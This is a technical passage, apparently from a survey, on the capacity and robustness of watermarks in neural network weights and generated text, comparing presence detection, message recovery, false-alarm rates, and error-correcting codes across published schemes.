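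Several earlier checks have the same limitation. *The Stable Signature* (2023), which trains an image generator to put a 48-bit message in every picture, compared ten random keys with the messages extracted from 1.4 million unmarked images. The average false-alarm rate matched the theory almost perfectly down to about one in a million, and was slightly lower than predicted beyond that. *LaWa* (2024) averaged over 100 messages and also found fewer false alarms than predicted at strict thresholds.

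An average below the prediction does not rule out high false-alarm rates for some keys. If unmarked images tend to decode to similar messages, most keys will produce fewer false alarms than the formula predicts, but a few will produce many more, and a sample of ten keys would probably include none of those few. Bits that are not perfectly fair can also be harmless. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, ran a statistical test on bits extracted from 100,000 unmarked images and found that they were not perfectly independent. At false-alarm rates of 1% or less, the detection rates calculated from theory still differed only slightly from those calculated from the unmarked images.

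### Detecting a message that the owner does not know

So far the owner has compared the extracted bits with a particular message, or with each entry in a register. A detector may also have to decide whether there is any message, for example when the register is too large to search or the message contains a date.

An error-correcting code does not by itself prevent false alarms. TrustMark, another image scheme, embeds 100 bits, including redundancy for error correction, and its own detector reports a mark whenever the extracted bits are close enough to any valid codeword. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the detectors of its four variants fired on between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images, counting an image if any of its four versions triggered the detector. When they instead required 74 of the 100 bits to match the expected message, there were no false alarms.

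Two studies measure how much harder it is to detect a watermark when its message is unknown. They watermark the text that a language model generates rather than the model's weights, but the statistical problem is the same.

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* uses a secret key and the preceding text to assign a random string of bits to every token (a word or word fragment) the model could write next, with one bit for each bit of the message. The model favours tokens whose strings agree with the message. To read the message, the decoder looks up the string for each token in the text and takes a majority vote on each bit of the message. Unmarked text should split the votes about evenly, so the detector measures how far they are from an even split.

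The researchers generated 1,000 answers of 250 to 350 tokens for each setting, with messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, longer messages lowered the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

A rough calculation explains the fall. Let z_i be the departure from an even split for bit i, in standard deviations. A detector without the message must ignore the sign of z_i, so it adds up the squares. In unmarked text, the sum for L bits averages L, with a standard deviation of √(2L). If a fixed amount of text at a fixed quality can hold only a fixed total signal, spreading it over four times as many bits doubles the noise, so the mark stands out by half as many standard deviations. A detector with the message can add up the z_i with the correct signs. The noise from separate bits partly cancels, and in this idealised case a longer message does not make the mark harder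 to detect.

*WARP* seems to report the opposite because it compared schemes with similar bit error rates and a known message, rather than a fixed amount of text. Its schemes with long messages detected marks more reliably than those with short ones. When 20% of the bits are wrong, a 50-bit message has 40 matches and a false-alarm probability of 1.2 × 10^−5, while a 100-bit message has 80 matches and a probability of 5.6 × 10^−10. Extra bits add evidence if each bit stays as reliable as before, but when the amount of text is fixed, each bit gets less of it and becomes less reliable.

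*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* also found a tradeoff between detecting a message and reading it. One version of its encoder tracks which bits are still weak and strengthens those first. This version recovered complete messages more often than the simpler one, but its marks were harder to detect. It brings every bit just past the halfway point, so no bit stands out from chance.

The same study found that published p-values for detecting unknown messages can be wrong. On 1,000 passages of human writing, two earlier schemes produced more false alarms than their own formulas allowed. Replacing the formulas with simulations of unmarked text brought the rates back within the stated limits.

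### WeaveMark's separate presence layers

*WEAVEMARK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause of inflated scores. Many text schemes split the vocabulary in two and favour one half, depending on the message bit. A detector that does not know the bit assumes that the favoured half is the one that supplied more tokens. But one half nearly always supplies more, even in unmarked text, so nearly every bit adds to the score.

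In unmarked text, the larger half exceeds an even split by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. Over k bits, this raises the average score from 0 to about 0.8√k, or 3.2 for 16 bits and 4.5 for 32. Allowing for random variation, a false-alarm rate of 1% should then require a threshold of about 4.6 for 16 bits and 5.9 for 32. Park and colleagues measured thresholds of 4.54 and 5.55 for BiMark, an earlier scheme that scores text in this way. A detector given the favoured half in advance would need a threshold of only 2.33.

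WeaveMark avoids the problem by separating the two tasks. It adjusts the model's choice of each token in ten successive layers, each with its own split of the vocabulary. Eight layers carry the message, and the other two carry a zero-bit mark, in which the favoured half depends only on the secret key and the preceding words. The detector can reconstruct that half without knowing the message, so it never has to pick the half that contains more of the text's tokens. The measured thresholds were 2.24 with 16-bit messages and 2.33 with 32-bit messages, practically the same as for an ordinary zero-bit test.

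At a false-alarm rate of 1%, those two layers detected marked text about as often as all ten of BiMark's layers. WeaveMark also recovered the complete 32-bit message from 71.17% of 200-token texts, compared with 19.40% for BiMark. Most of that difference comes from WeaveMark's error-correcting code, which BiMark lacks. In a separate test, adding the same code to BiMark raised its recovery rate from 20.78% to 80.59%.

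Without presence layers, when all ten layers carried the message, WeaveMark recovered 89.84% of 32-bit messages from texts of the same length. Reserving two layers for a reliable yes-or-no answer therefore lowered message recovery by about 19 percentage points.

An alternative that appears to use less capacity is to add check bits to the message. A random string passes a check of c bits with a probability of about 2^−c, so ten check bits would reduce false alarms to about one in 1,000. But a single wrong bit left after error correction usually makes the check fail, whereas a presence layer can still pass after losing many of its votes.

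## How many bits a network can carry

A network with a million weights has room for many millions of bits, but an owner can reliably read back far fewer. Capacity can mean the number of bits that fit in the stored weights, the number that training can embed without error, or the number that can still be read after an adversary has changed the model.

### Bits that fit in the weights

Networks often store each weight as a 32-bit number, and the lowest bits of that number barely affect its value. Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, measured how many of these bits they could overwrite before a model's accuracy dropped. They trained ten models to sort 15,356 malware samples into ten families, then overwrote the lowest bits of every trained weight with other information, increasing the number of bits by one each time.

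Overwriting 19 to 27 of the 32 bits in each weight, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by about 1%. A convolutional network with 1.5 million weights could hold 3.72 megabytes this way, or about 30 million bits. For networks that had been pretrained on other images, these figures cover only the layers retrained on malware. In one such network, InceptionV3, only 14 bits per weight could be overwritten in the pretrained layers, compared with 25 in the retrained layers.

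The highest results are surprising because overwriting the lowest 27 bits of a weight in the standard floating-point format could make it thousands of times larger or smaller. The lowest 23 bits hold the weight's digits, and the next eight set its scale. A model that still works after such changes either stores its weights in another format or depends on little more than their signs.

The model doesn't need these bits, so they can hold a message, but anyone can also erase them without harming the model. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not robust. Erasing the message requires no key and can happen by accident. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) set the low-order bits of nine image classifiers to zero to reduce the energy the models use. They could clear 18 to 24 bits per weight before accuracy on their test images fell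 by more than 1%.

A message in the lowest 16 bits would also disappear if someone converted the model to bfloat16, a common format that keeps only the upper half of each 32-bit number. Repeating the message would not help, because the conversion would erase every copy.

### Bits that training can embed without error

In their basic scheme, Uchida and colleagues read each bit from the sign of a projection of the whole weight vector, so the message does not depend on the last digits of any weight. They advised keeping the message shorter than this vector, reasoning that a longer one would make the problem overdetermined, with more conditions than weights.

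Later tests went well past that limit. The survey by Li and colleagues reports that the scheme embedded 1,024 bits in a vector of 576 weights, 2,048 bits in 1,152 weights and 4,096 bits in 2,304 weights, all without error. When the message was twice as long, 28% of the bits were wrong in the 576-weight vector and 26% in the 1,152-weight vector. The largest message tested in the 2,304-weight vector was 4,096 bits.

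The advice to use fewer bits than weights would be right if each bit fixed the exact value of a projection. But a bit fixes only the sign, so half of all possible weight vectors satisfy it. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often random conditions of this kind can all hold at once. For L bits and M weights, the probability that a suitable weight vector exists is

P = Σ C(L − 1, k) / 2^(L − 1), summed over k from 0 to M − 1.

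With one weight and two bits, for example, each bit requires the weight to be either positive or negative, and the two requirements agree half the time. The probability that some choice of weights satisfies every bit is always one half when L = 2M. For large M, it drops from almost 1 to almost 0 as L increases through a narrow range around 2M, so the limit is about two bits per weight.

Using Cover's result to explain the watermark's limits is an inference, but we can check it against the published error rates. The table combines the survey's figures with those of Li, Tondi and Barni, who also tried messages slightly longer than twice the number of weights.

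| Weights | Message bits | Bits per weight | Chance that suitable weights exist | Bit errors, basic scheme | Bit errors, ST-DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,024 | 1.78 | over 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 576 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 8% | 15.7% | 0% |
| 576 | 2,048 | 3.56 | practically none | 28.3% | 5% |
| 1,152 | 2,048 | 1.78 | over 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,152 | 2,400 | 2.08 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1,152 | 4,096 | 3.56 | practically none | 26.2% | 13.8% |
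| 2,304 | 4,096 | 1.78 | over 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,304 | 4,800 | 2.08 | 0.3% | 11.9% | 0% |

The basic scheme worked in every row where a solution is almost certain under Cover's formula, and failed in every row where one is unlikely. However, the tests only place the limit between 1.78 and 2.08 bits per weight.

Training can also fail below Cover's limit for the basic scheme. In two other networks, Li, Tondi and Barni used the scheme to embed 1,000 and 1,024 bits in vectors of 576 weights, and about 13% of the bits were wrong in each. Suitable weights almost certainly existed, but training did not find them.

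The formula also does not explain how many bits go wrong above the ceiling. Training could embed 1,024 of the 1,200 bits correctly and leave the other 176 to chance, which would make about 88 bits wrong, or 7%. The actual error rate was more than twice that. The loss function penalises errors in all the bits together and has no mechanism for sacrificing some bits to keep the rest correct.

ST-DM can exceed two bits per weight because its decoder divides the possible projections into many cells that alternate between 0 and 1. The weights that satisfy a bit no longer form a single half-space, so Cover's count does not apply. Narrower cells would in principle allow still more bits, but training fails if the cells are too narrow, as it did with β = 30. Narrower cells would also move the message towards the last digits of the weights, where small changes can erase it.

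Long messages also affected accuracy differently in the two schemes. Li, Tondi and Barni spread 7,168 bits over three layers, and both schemes embedded them without error. The network misclassified 9.97% of test images with the basic scheme and 8.31% with ST-DM, compared with 8.73% for an unmarked network.

### Bits that survive an adversary

None of these figures says how much of the message an owner could recover from a modified copy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, define capacity as what remains after the most damaging change an adversary can afford. The embedded message m has L bits, m̂ is the message the decoder reads after the attack, and θ is the change to the weights. The capacity is

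C(δ, L) = min over θ of [ max over p(m) of I(m; m̂) ],

where the minimum covers only changes that lower the model's accuracy by at most δ. The mutual information I(m; m̂) is the number of bits that the reading reveals about the original message. The adversary chooses the change that lets the least information through. The owner then chooses how often to use each possible message, p(m), to get the most through.

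Nobody can calculate this for a real network, because it would mean searching every possible change to the weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore use a bound based on the bit error rate. If ε is the highest error rate that the adversary can cause within the accuracy limit, then

C ≤ L × (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε).

H(ε) is the uncertainty about whether a given bit is wrong. It is 0 when no bits are wrong and 1 when half are wrong, in which case the bits carry no information.

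Suppose an attack flips 11% of the bits in a 2,048-bit message. H(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so the message can reliably carry at most about 1,024 bits of information. Only about 225 bits are wrong, but their positions are unknown, so the owner has to use about half the message for redundancy to locate them.

In an early test by Uchida and colleagues, a message survived the embedding of a second one better when the marked layer was larger. Embedding a second 256-bit message flipped 30.9% of the first message's bits in a vector of 576 weights, 8.6% in one of 1,152 and 0.4% in one of 2,304. By the formula, the first message could still have carried about 28, 148 and 246 bits, respectively. All three vectors had room for both messages by Cover's count, so having enough room does not guarantee that the first message survives when training adds the second.

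### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that each bit flips independently at random. If the errors follow a pattern, an owner who knows the pattern can transmit more information than the bound allows. For example, if the attack always scrambled the same 225 positions, the owner could leave them empty and use the remaining 1,823. The bound is therefore reliable only against an adversary who can spread errors unpredictably.

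Such an adversary is a reasonable worst case. *Capacity and Random-Coding Exponents for Channel Coding with Side Information*, a theoretical study of watermarking, proves that when both the data and the message are binary, random flipping is the most damaging attack among the kinds it considers.

The error rate in the formula should come from the worst possible attack, but an experiment can measure only the attacks someone has tried. A stronger attack would lower the estimate, so the measured value is an upper limit on the true capacity. Real error-correcting codes also carry somewhat fewer bits than the limit, especially for short messages.

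To get a low estimate of capacity, Li, Zhao and colleagues assumed an adversary who has the owner's secret key and 10% of the training data, and who overwrites the message with a random one. This attack produced lower estimates than fine-tuning or pruning. Giving the adversary 20% or 30% of the data lowered the estimates further, so a capacity figure means little without a description of the adversary.

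### The price of a 1,024-bit payload

An owner mostly needs to know how long a message to embed for a given payload. Accuracy limits the choice from two sides. Embedding a longer message costs the owner some accuracy, and attacking the message costs the adversary some. Li, Zhao and colleagues set a total tolerated loss Δ, measured from the unmarked model. Copies damaged beyond Δ are not worth protecting. The owner looks for the shortest message for which

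F(L) + A(L) ≥ Δ,

where F(L) is the accuracy lost to embedding and A(L) is the further loss the adversary must accept to push the capacity down to the payload.

They tested six schemes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10 images and a 1,024-bit payload, about the size they give for a standard digital signature. Two of the schemes read weights. A third, MTLSign, reads each bit by passing the hidden layers' response to a trigger through a small added classifier. The other three use ordinary trigger sets, in which each predicted label stood for three bits of the message. One uses images with an added marker pattern, one uses ordinary training images, and one uses images near the decision boundary.

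| Scheme | Message needed, Δ = 1% | Δ = 2% | Δ = 3% | Δ = 1%, repeated verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scheme (Uchida) | 1,600 bits | 2,100 | 3,600 | 1,350 |
| ST-DM | 3,900 bits | at least 8,192 | at least 8,192 | 2,500 |
| MTLSign | 1,300 bits | 1,600 | 1,900 | 1,250 |
| Marker-pattern triggers | 1,500 bits | 1,900 | 4,100 | 1,400 |
| Ordinary images (exponential weighting) | 1,800 bits | 2,800 | 5,000 | 1,650 |
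| Boundary images (frontier stitching) | 1,450 bits | 1,850 | 2,800 | 1,350 |

At a 1% tolerated loss, the messages themselves lowered accuracy by 0.12 to 0.38 percentage points. Protecting more heavily damaged copies requires much more redundancy. For the basic scheme, raising the tolerated loss from 1% to 3% more than doubles the message's length.

The trigger sets did about as well as the basic scheme, even though their decoders use only labels. They needed about 480 to 600 triggers for the payload at Δ = 1%, far more than the 30 to 50 in the black-box schemes described earlier. An owner who only has to give each customer a number would need a small fraction of these triggers.

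An adversary without the key would presumably do less damage. Li, Zhao and colleagues work out a case where the triggers look just like ordinary inputs, so the adversary's changes erase trigger labels only as fast as they lower ordinary accuracy. With ten classes, 100,000 training examples and a 1% tolerated loss, their method gives a message of about 1,060 bits when the entropy is calculated exactly. This is only 36 bits more than the payload, whereas ordinary-image triggers needed 1,800 bits in the experiment.

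Real networks probably fall between these figures. The fine-tuning tests by Adi and colleagues and by Ngo and colleagues showed that a network can lose many of its trigger labels and remain useful, so the assumption of equal losses is too favourable to the owner.

### Why ST-DM looks best in one test and worst in another

Li, Tondi and Barni introduced ST-DM to carry a larger payload with less effect on accuracy and practically no loss of robustness. In the comparison above, it needed by far the longest message. Li, Zhao and colleagues call ST-DM's capacity "extremely small" because slight changes to the model remove the embedded information.

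Both results can be right, because ST-DM raises the number of bits that training can embed without error, while the later study measured how many survive a deliberate attack. If the bound holds exactly at the reported lengths, an adversary who stays within the 1% limit could flip about 7% of the basic scheme's 1,600 bits but about 21% of ST-DM's 3,900.

Both results follow from the decoder's narrow cells, which make a bit easy to write but also easy to flip. Wider cells would protect the message better but make it harder to embed. When Li, Tondi and Barni made the cells ten times as wide, 4.7% of the bits in a 1,024-bit message were wrong before anyone had modified the network.

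The original claim about robustness also rested on narrower evidence than the later test. Li, Tondi and Barni checked fine-tuning and pruning, but left overwriting to future work. Even in their own traffic-sign test, retraining left 51% of ST-DM's bits wrong and 42% of the basic scheme's, and they reported that both schemes shared the same weakness. By the capacity formula, nothing remains of a 256-bit ST-DM message and about five bits remain of a basic-scheme message of the same length. Neither would identify a customer, so the difference has little practical value.

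ST-DM may still be a reasonable choice for an owner who expects only mild changes. It did poorly against an adversary who holds the key, but the experiment does not show how it compares when the key stays secret.

### Reading the message a hundred times

An adversary who wants to keep the model accurate will stop altering it as soon as the message is decoded incorrectly. Many of the flipped bits should then lie just past the decoder's boundary, so slightly different readings may still return the right value. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore read the message 100 times with small random variations and take a majority vote on each bit.

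A verifier with white-box access can vary the weights directly, but one with black-box access has to vary the triggers instead. The researchers recorded how 10,000 small weight changes affected the watermark's loss and matched each one with a key change that had the same effect. They then trained a generator to produce more such key changes. The method works on models that are already watermarked, because it changes only how the verifier reads them.

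At Δ = 1%, repeated verification shortened the required message from 1,600 to 1,350 bits for the basic scheme and from 3,900 to 2,500 bits for ST-DM. The reduction was largest for ST-DM, which fits the explanation that its bits cross their boundaries easily and often do not go far past them.

The gain in accuracy is less certain for the basic scheme. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that embedding 1,600 bits lowers accuracy by 0.296 percentage points in the ordinary test but by 0.199 in the repeated one, even though repeated reading does not affect embedding.

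A second version also trains the network to give the right message under these variations. This shortened the messages a little further at Δ = 1%, but the extra training usually reduced accuracy more than the shorter messages helped it. For boundary-image triggers, the accuracy loss rose from 0.124 to 0.235 points. The researchers therefore recommend the version without extra training.

Their description of repeated verification as a way to transmit beyond the capacity is misleading for white-box schemes. A verifier with the weights already has all the information the attacked model contains, so reading it again adds none. The first decoder discarded some of that information by keeping only the sign of each projection, and the vote recovers part of it. With black-box access, new triggers do provide new information, but they require many more queries. Reading 1,350 bits from 450 triggers 100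 times takes 45,000 queries, which the operator of a suspect service might notice.

### Capacity without a payload

A zero-bit mark has no payload, but an owner can create many different ones. If the owner draws the trigger labels at random, a model marked with one key matches any other key only by chance, however many keys there are. The number of keys is limited only when someone has to search through them.

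Information theorists study this situation as identification, in which the receiver checks only whether one particular message was sent, rather than working out which message was sent as in ordinary transmission. Rudolf Ahlswede and Gunter Dueck showed in 1989 that identification allows vastly more messages. *Doubly-Exponential Identification via Channels* (2021) explains that n uses of a channel of capacity C allow about 2^(nC) different messages for transmission and about 2^(2^(nC)) for identification.

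For example, each person could have a secret string of 1,024 ten-bit symbols. To identify themselves, they send a random position in their string and the symbol at that position, which takes 20 bits. To check whether the sender is Alice, a receiver looks up that position in Alice's string and compares the symbols.

The Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code, provides 2^100 such strings, any two of which agree in at most nine positions. The wrong person therefore passes the test at most nine times in 1,024. The same 20 bits could distinguish only about a million people if they were used as an ordinary number.

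But the receiver could not use those 20 bits to identify an unknown sender, because comparing them with all 2^100 strings would produce 2^90 matches. Similarly, a verifier can use a zero-bit mark to test one suspected key with little information, but not to identify an unknown key.

The random choice of position is essential because, without randomness in the encoding, the number of identifiable messages for the usual discrete channels grows only as a single exponential, as *Deterministic identification over channels with finite output* (2024) recounts. Sender and receiver can increase the number further by sharing randomness in advance, such as a secret watermark key.

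*Identification in the Presence of Side Information with Application to Watermarking* (Steinberg and Merhav, 2001) applied identification theory to watermarks in text, images and sound. Steinberg and Merhav reasoned that most watermark decoders do not need to recover a full message. Their model treats the attacker as a channel that alters each part of the data independently. But fine-tuning changes a network's weights together, so the theory does not give a usable number of keys for a real network.

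For a single zero-bit mark, a more practical measure is how quickly the risk of missing it falls as the owner embeds it in more data. Merhav and Sabbag (2005) studied this rate with a limit on false alarms and proved that the best embedding and detection strategy beats the common method of adding a fixed signal.

*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* finds that identifying the user behind a marked text takes more text as the number of users grows, while detecting the mark does not. A text can therefore be long enough to prove that a model wrote it but too short to show who used the model. Extracting a message takes a length of text proportional to the number of bits in the message. In tests on three language models, detection was already reliable at lengths where attribution did not yet work.

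### Can labels alone carry a mark?

When someone copies a model by querying it, the watermark can reach the copy only through the model's answers, which limits how many bits it can carry. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that a service that returns only the top label has no room for a watermark. The information in an answer is limited to the entropy of the labels, H(X), and conveying the correct label already uses all of it. Adding a watermark would exceed that limit and make errors inevitable.

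This holds only if every answer must match the unmarked model's. A service that is willing to change a few answers has room for a mark. If it changes 1% of its answers in a ten-class task, the choice of which answers to change, and to what, can carry

H(0.01) + 0.01 × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.11 bits per query.

Over 50,000 queries, that comes to about 5,600 bits. The surrogate would not learn all of them, but a zero-bit mark needs very few.

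Xu and colleagues propose a related solution, though they explain it differently. Their method compares each query with a set of secret triggers and changes the label more often when the two are similar. These changed labels make room for the mark. Xu and colleagues instead argue that N queries together have N times the capacity of one, which is more than enough for the mark. But N queries also need N times as many correct labels, so by their first argument there would still be no room.

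Their own experiments show that watermarks can pass to a surrogate model through labels. They copied CIFAR-10 classifiers with two extraction methods, Knockoff and JBDA-TR, and measured how often the surrogates gave the chosen label to triggers that unprotected models classified differently.

| Scheme | Knockoff, full answers | Knockoff, labels only | JBDA-TR, full answers | JBDA-TR, labels only |
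|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 49.1% | 49.4% | 45.8% | 47.1% |
| Entangled watermarking | 39.9% | 8.9% | 25.6% | 6.7% |
| Composite triggers | 43.8% | 26.4% | 24.4% | 17.0% |
| MEA-Defender | 61.8% | 40.8% | 44.4% | 11.6% |
| Neural Honeytrace | 65.0% | 47.8% | 53.6% | 49.2% |

Restricting the copier to labels weakened most marks, sometimes severely, but removed none. DAWN's mark was not weakened because it already consists of wrong labels. T2S, the scheme that simulates extraction, did even better in its own label-only test on CIFAR-10.

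The smaller amount of information means that verifying the mark takes more queries. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the number of queries needed for a reliable test grows with the inverse square of the success rate. For entangled watermarking under Knockoff, the fall in success rate from 39.9% to 8.9% raises the number needed from about 490 to about 9,800.

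## Why presence outlasts the message when a model is modified

When someone modifies a marked model, the decoder usually misreads part of the message long before a detector fails to find the mark. Recovering the complete message requires every bit to be correct, while a presence test adds up the evidence from all the bits and tolerates many errors.

### Margins

In the basic scheme by Uchida and colleagues, the decoder reads each bit from the sign of X_j·w, a projection of the weights. The bit's margin is the projection's distance from zero, the decision boundary. If a modification changes the weights by Δ, the projection moves by X_j·Δ, and the bit flips only if this movement is towards zero and larger than the margin.

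Ordinary fine-tuning and compression do not depend on the secret key, so they push some projections towards the boundary and others away from it. For a random key with entries of variance 1, the movement X_j·Δ is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the length of Δ. The table applies this to a 256-bit message, assuming all bits start with the same margin and flip independently. An unmarked model would match 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8.

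| Margin, in standard deviations of the movement | Bits wrong | Chance that all 256 bits are right | Matches above chance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 71% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.3% | 15.3 |
| 1 | 16% | 6 × 10^−20 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1 × 10^−41 | 6.1 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 9 × 10^−58 | 3.2 |

A modification that flips 2.3% of the bits almost rules out a perfect reading but hardly weakens the evidence that the mark is present.

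Training the mark longer can widen the margins. *MeMark* (2026) marks spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. After 1,200 training steps, one of its 20 marks had 53 matching bits, and fine-tuning reduced that to 45, too few to pass the test. After 2,000 steps, the same mark had 59 matching bits before fine-tuning and 56 after.

A detector can also use the size of each projection as well as its sign, in which case it may detect the watermark but fail to recover the full message, or the reverse. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, project a hidden layer's activations onto secret directions, one per bit. Their presence score is the average of these projections, each counted as positive when it points to the correct bit. The reported accuracies rise in steps of 12.5%, which suggests eight-bit messages.

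In one test on LLaMA-3-8B, distillation lowered the score only from 4.00 to 3.17, but just five of the eight bits were still correct. An unmarked model would match at least five by chance 36% of the time. Fine-tuning a DeepSeek model lowered the score from 3.75 to 0.66 but left every bit correct. An unmarked Qwen model scored 1.37, so a single threshold high enough to reject it would also have rejected the fine-tuned DeepSeek model.

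### A 256-bit message with 30% of its bits wrong

Suppose fine-tuning leaves 30% of the bits in a 256-bit message wrong. If the errors are independent, the decoder reads the whole message correctly with probability 0.7^256, or about 2 × 10^−40. But about 179 bits still match, which is 6.4 standard deviations above chance. An unmarked model would match a randomly drawn message at least that well with probability about 8 × 10^−11.

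The remaining bits can also identify a customer, but by the capacity bound, the damaged message can reliably carry at most 256 × (1 − H(0.3)), or about 30 bits of payload. The owner can use this capacity only by adding redundancy to the message before release, because no decoder can correct errors without it.

Random messages provide such redundancy. If a company gives each of 10,000 customers a random 256-bit message, it needs only 14 bits to number the customers, and the remaining bits make the messages differ in many positions. The damaged message would match the right customer's entry in about 179 positions and the next closest entry in about 159. If the company instead used all 256 bits for unrelated details, such as dates and licence terms, it would have no list of possible messages to compare with the damaged one and could not recover the details.

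The next table shows when each use of the message fails. The two tests that compare messages have a false-alarm probability of at most 0.1%.

| What the owner wants to know | Matching bits needed | Error rate at which about half the marked copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is this known message present? | 154 | 40% |
| Which of 10,000 customers received this copy? | 170 | 34% |
| What is the whole message, without error correction? | 256 | 0.3% |

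The gap between presence and customer identity is small because the register contains only 10,000 entries. A larger register would widen the gap, until the payload exceeded what the damaged message could carry.

### Spreading each bit over more weights

An owner can protect a bit by spreading it over more weights. If each of S weights contributes equally, the projection grows in proportion to S. Independent changes to the weights partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with √S. Using four times as many weights therefore doubles the margin relative to that effect. In the first table, raising the margin from 1 to 2 standard deviations lowers the error rate from 16% to 2.3%.

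Tondi and colleagues used this to extend fixed weights to messages of up to 2,048 bits. For bit i, the owner sets each of its S weights to w_j = u_i x_j, where u_i is +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, and x_j comes from a secret random sequence. The decoder computes Σ x_j w_j over those weights and reads the bit from the sign of the sum. Before any modification, every term equals u_i x_j², so the sum has the correct sign.

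In one experiment, a network trained to recognise computer-generated faces carried a 256-bit watermark. After researchers retrained it to distinguish cats from horses, 16.8% of the bits were wrong with one weight per bit, 4.7% with three and 1.2% with 12. Making the weights 1.5 times as large removed the remaining errors at 12 weights per bit.

The square-root rule predicts the improvement from one to three weights almost exactly, but predicts practically no errors at 12 weights, where three bits were wrong. One likely reason is that the random sequence gives some bits smaller weights, and therefore smaller margins, than others. Retraining may also change some weights together, so their effects do not cancel.

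Spreading each bit over several weights leaves fewer weights for the network's task. With 1,024 bits and 18 weights per bit, the mark filled 70% of two layers, and the face detector's test error rose from 0.55% to 4.4%. Smaller marks usually had little effect on accuracy.

### Changing only the message length

Few experiments on models vary only the message length. The results from Tondi and colleagues include four such comparisons, with the same network, number of weights per bit, mark strength and number of marked layers.

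| Original task | Weights per bit | Message length | Bits wrong after fine-tuning | Bits wrong after training on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1 | 256 → 1,024 | 18.8% → 25.9% | 10.2% → 14.2% |
| Traffic signs | 25 | 1,024 → 2,048 | 0.09% → 0.04% | 0% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 256 → 1,024 | 14.5% → 19.0% | 33.2% → 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 256 → 1,024 | 0% → 0% | 0.01% → 0.48% |

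Longer messages had almost the same low error rates as shorter ones when there were enough weights per bit, because each new bit had its own weights and did not weaken the others. But at the same error rate, a longer message is harder to recover in full. An error rate of 0.48% in 1,024 bits means about five wrong bits, which is harmless for a presence test, but the message is wrong without error correction.

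A network has a limited number of spare weights, so it is also useful to compare messages of different lengths that use the same number of weights. Two of the face detectors each used 12,288 weights for the mark. After retraining on cats and horses, 0.78% of the bits were wrong in the 1,024-bit message (about eight bits) and 1.02% in the 2,048-bit message (about 21 bits). The longer message had half as many weights per bit. This comparison is weaker evidence because the longer message also occupied four layers instead of two.

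The basic scheme has no separate weights for each bit. When Tondi and colleagues tested it with 128, 256 and 1,024 bits, it partly withstood fine-tuning only at 128 bits, with 6% to 9% of the bits wrong. After training on another task, the error rate was above 17% at every length. The researchers say the scheme is not robust, which is correct for the message. But if 17% of the bits in a 128-bit message were wrong, the number of correct bits would still be more than seven standard deviations above chance.

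This result also conflicts with the earlier fine-tuning test by Li, Tondi and Barni, in which the same scheme showed no errors after 120 epochs. The later test used a different type of network, whose marked layer may have been more sensitive to retraining.

Studies of marked text, where space is tighter, have varied payload length more systematically:

- With the text length fixed at 200 tokens, Park and colleagues recovered 99.1% of complete 12-bit messages, 89.4% of 32-bit messages and 25.6% of 64-bit messages.
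- In *ClockMark* (2026), doubling the payload from 32 to 64 bits raised the bit error rate from 6.6% to 14.0%. The detector still found 97.2% of marked texts, compared with 98.8% before, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.
- *DHMark* (2026) scaled its redundancy with the payload, using three equations for each bit. The average share of marked texts that passed verification still fell from 98.9% at 32 bits to 84.8% at 128 bits.

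In *DHMark*, adding redundancy in proportion to the payload did not prevent losses because all the equations had to share the same evidence. If a network has spare weights, the owner can use them to carry the extra bits.

### Repetition and error-correcting codes

Writing each bit several times gives the decoder more evidence, but a majority vote wastes some of it. If three copies of a bit each have a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote lowers the chance of error to 2.8%. Adding up the three projections before reading the sign lowers it to 1.3%, because a strong projection can outweigh two weak ones.

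Error-correcting codes use redundancy more efficiently than repetition does, but most fail abruptly once there are too many errors. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested one in a forensic mark. The mark's 128-bit payload is intended to show when someone stole a language model and from which server. The owner encodes the payload as 511 bits with a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, and spreads these bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer.

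The owner also makes the mark perpendicular to the gradient of the loss on a batch of text. Training on that text would first move the weights along this gradient, so fine-tuning should disturb the mark less. Embedding takes a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the embedded bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the payload without error.

The code alone does not explain this success at an error rate close to 3%, which would mean about 15 errors in 511 bits. Its 64 check bits guarantee the correction of only about seven, or 1.4%. The real error rate may have been much lower, or the decoder may have used the fact that the payload fills only 128 of the code's 447 information positions. If the other 319 hold known values, errors there do not matter.

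A code better matched to the payload would leave a wider safety margin. A standard BCH code of the same length with room for 130 payload bits can correct 55 errors, or 10.8% of its bits.

The fine-tuning test was also much milder than the theft the study describes, in which the thief compresses the weights heavily before sending them out, then restores the model by further training. For one model, the researchers used a billion tokens for this further training, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. They report no test of the mark after compression and state that they did not test deliberate removal. The result supports tracing a stolen copy after light fine-tuning, but not yet after the full attack.

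Error-correcting codes help only with recovering the payload. A presence test can compare all 511 embedded bits with the known codeword, and would still succeed at error rates far higher than the decoder could correct.

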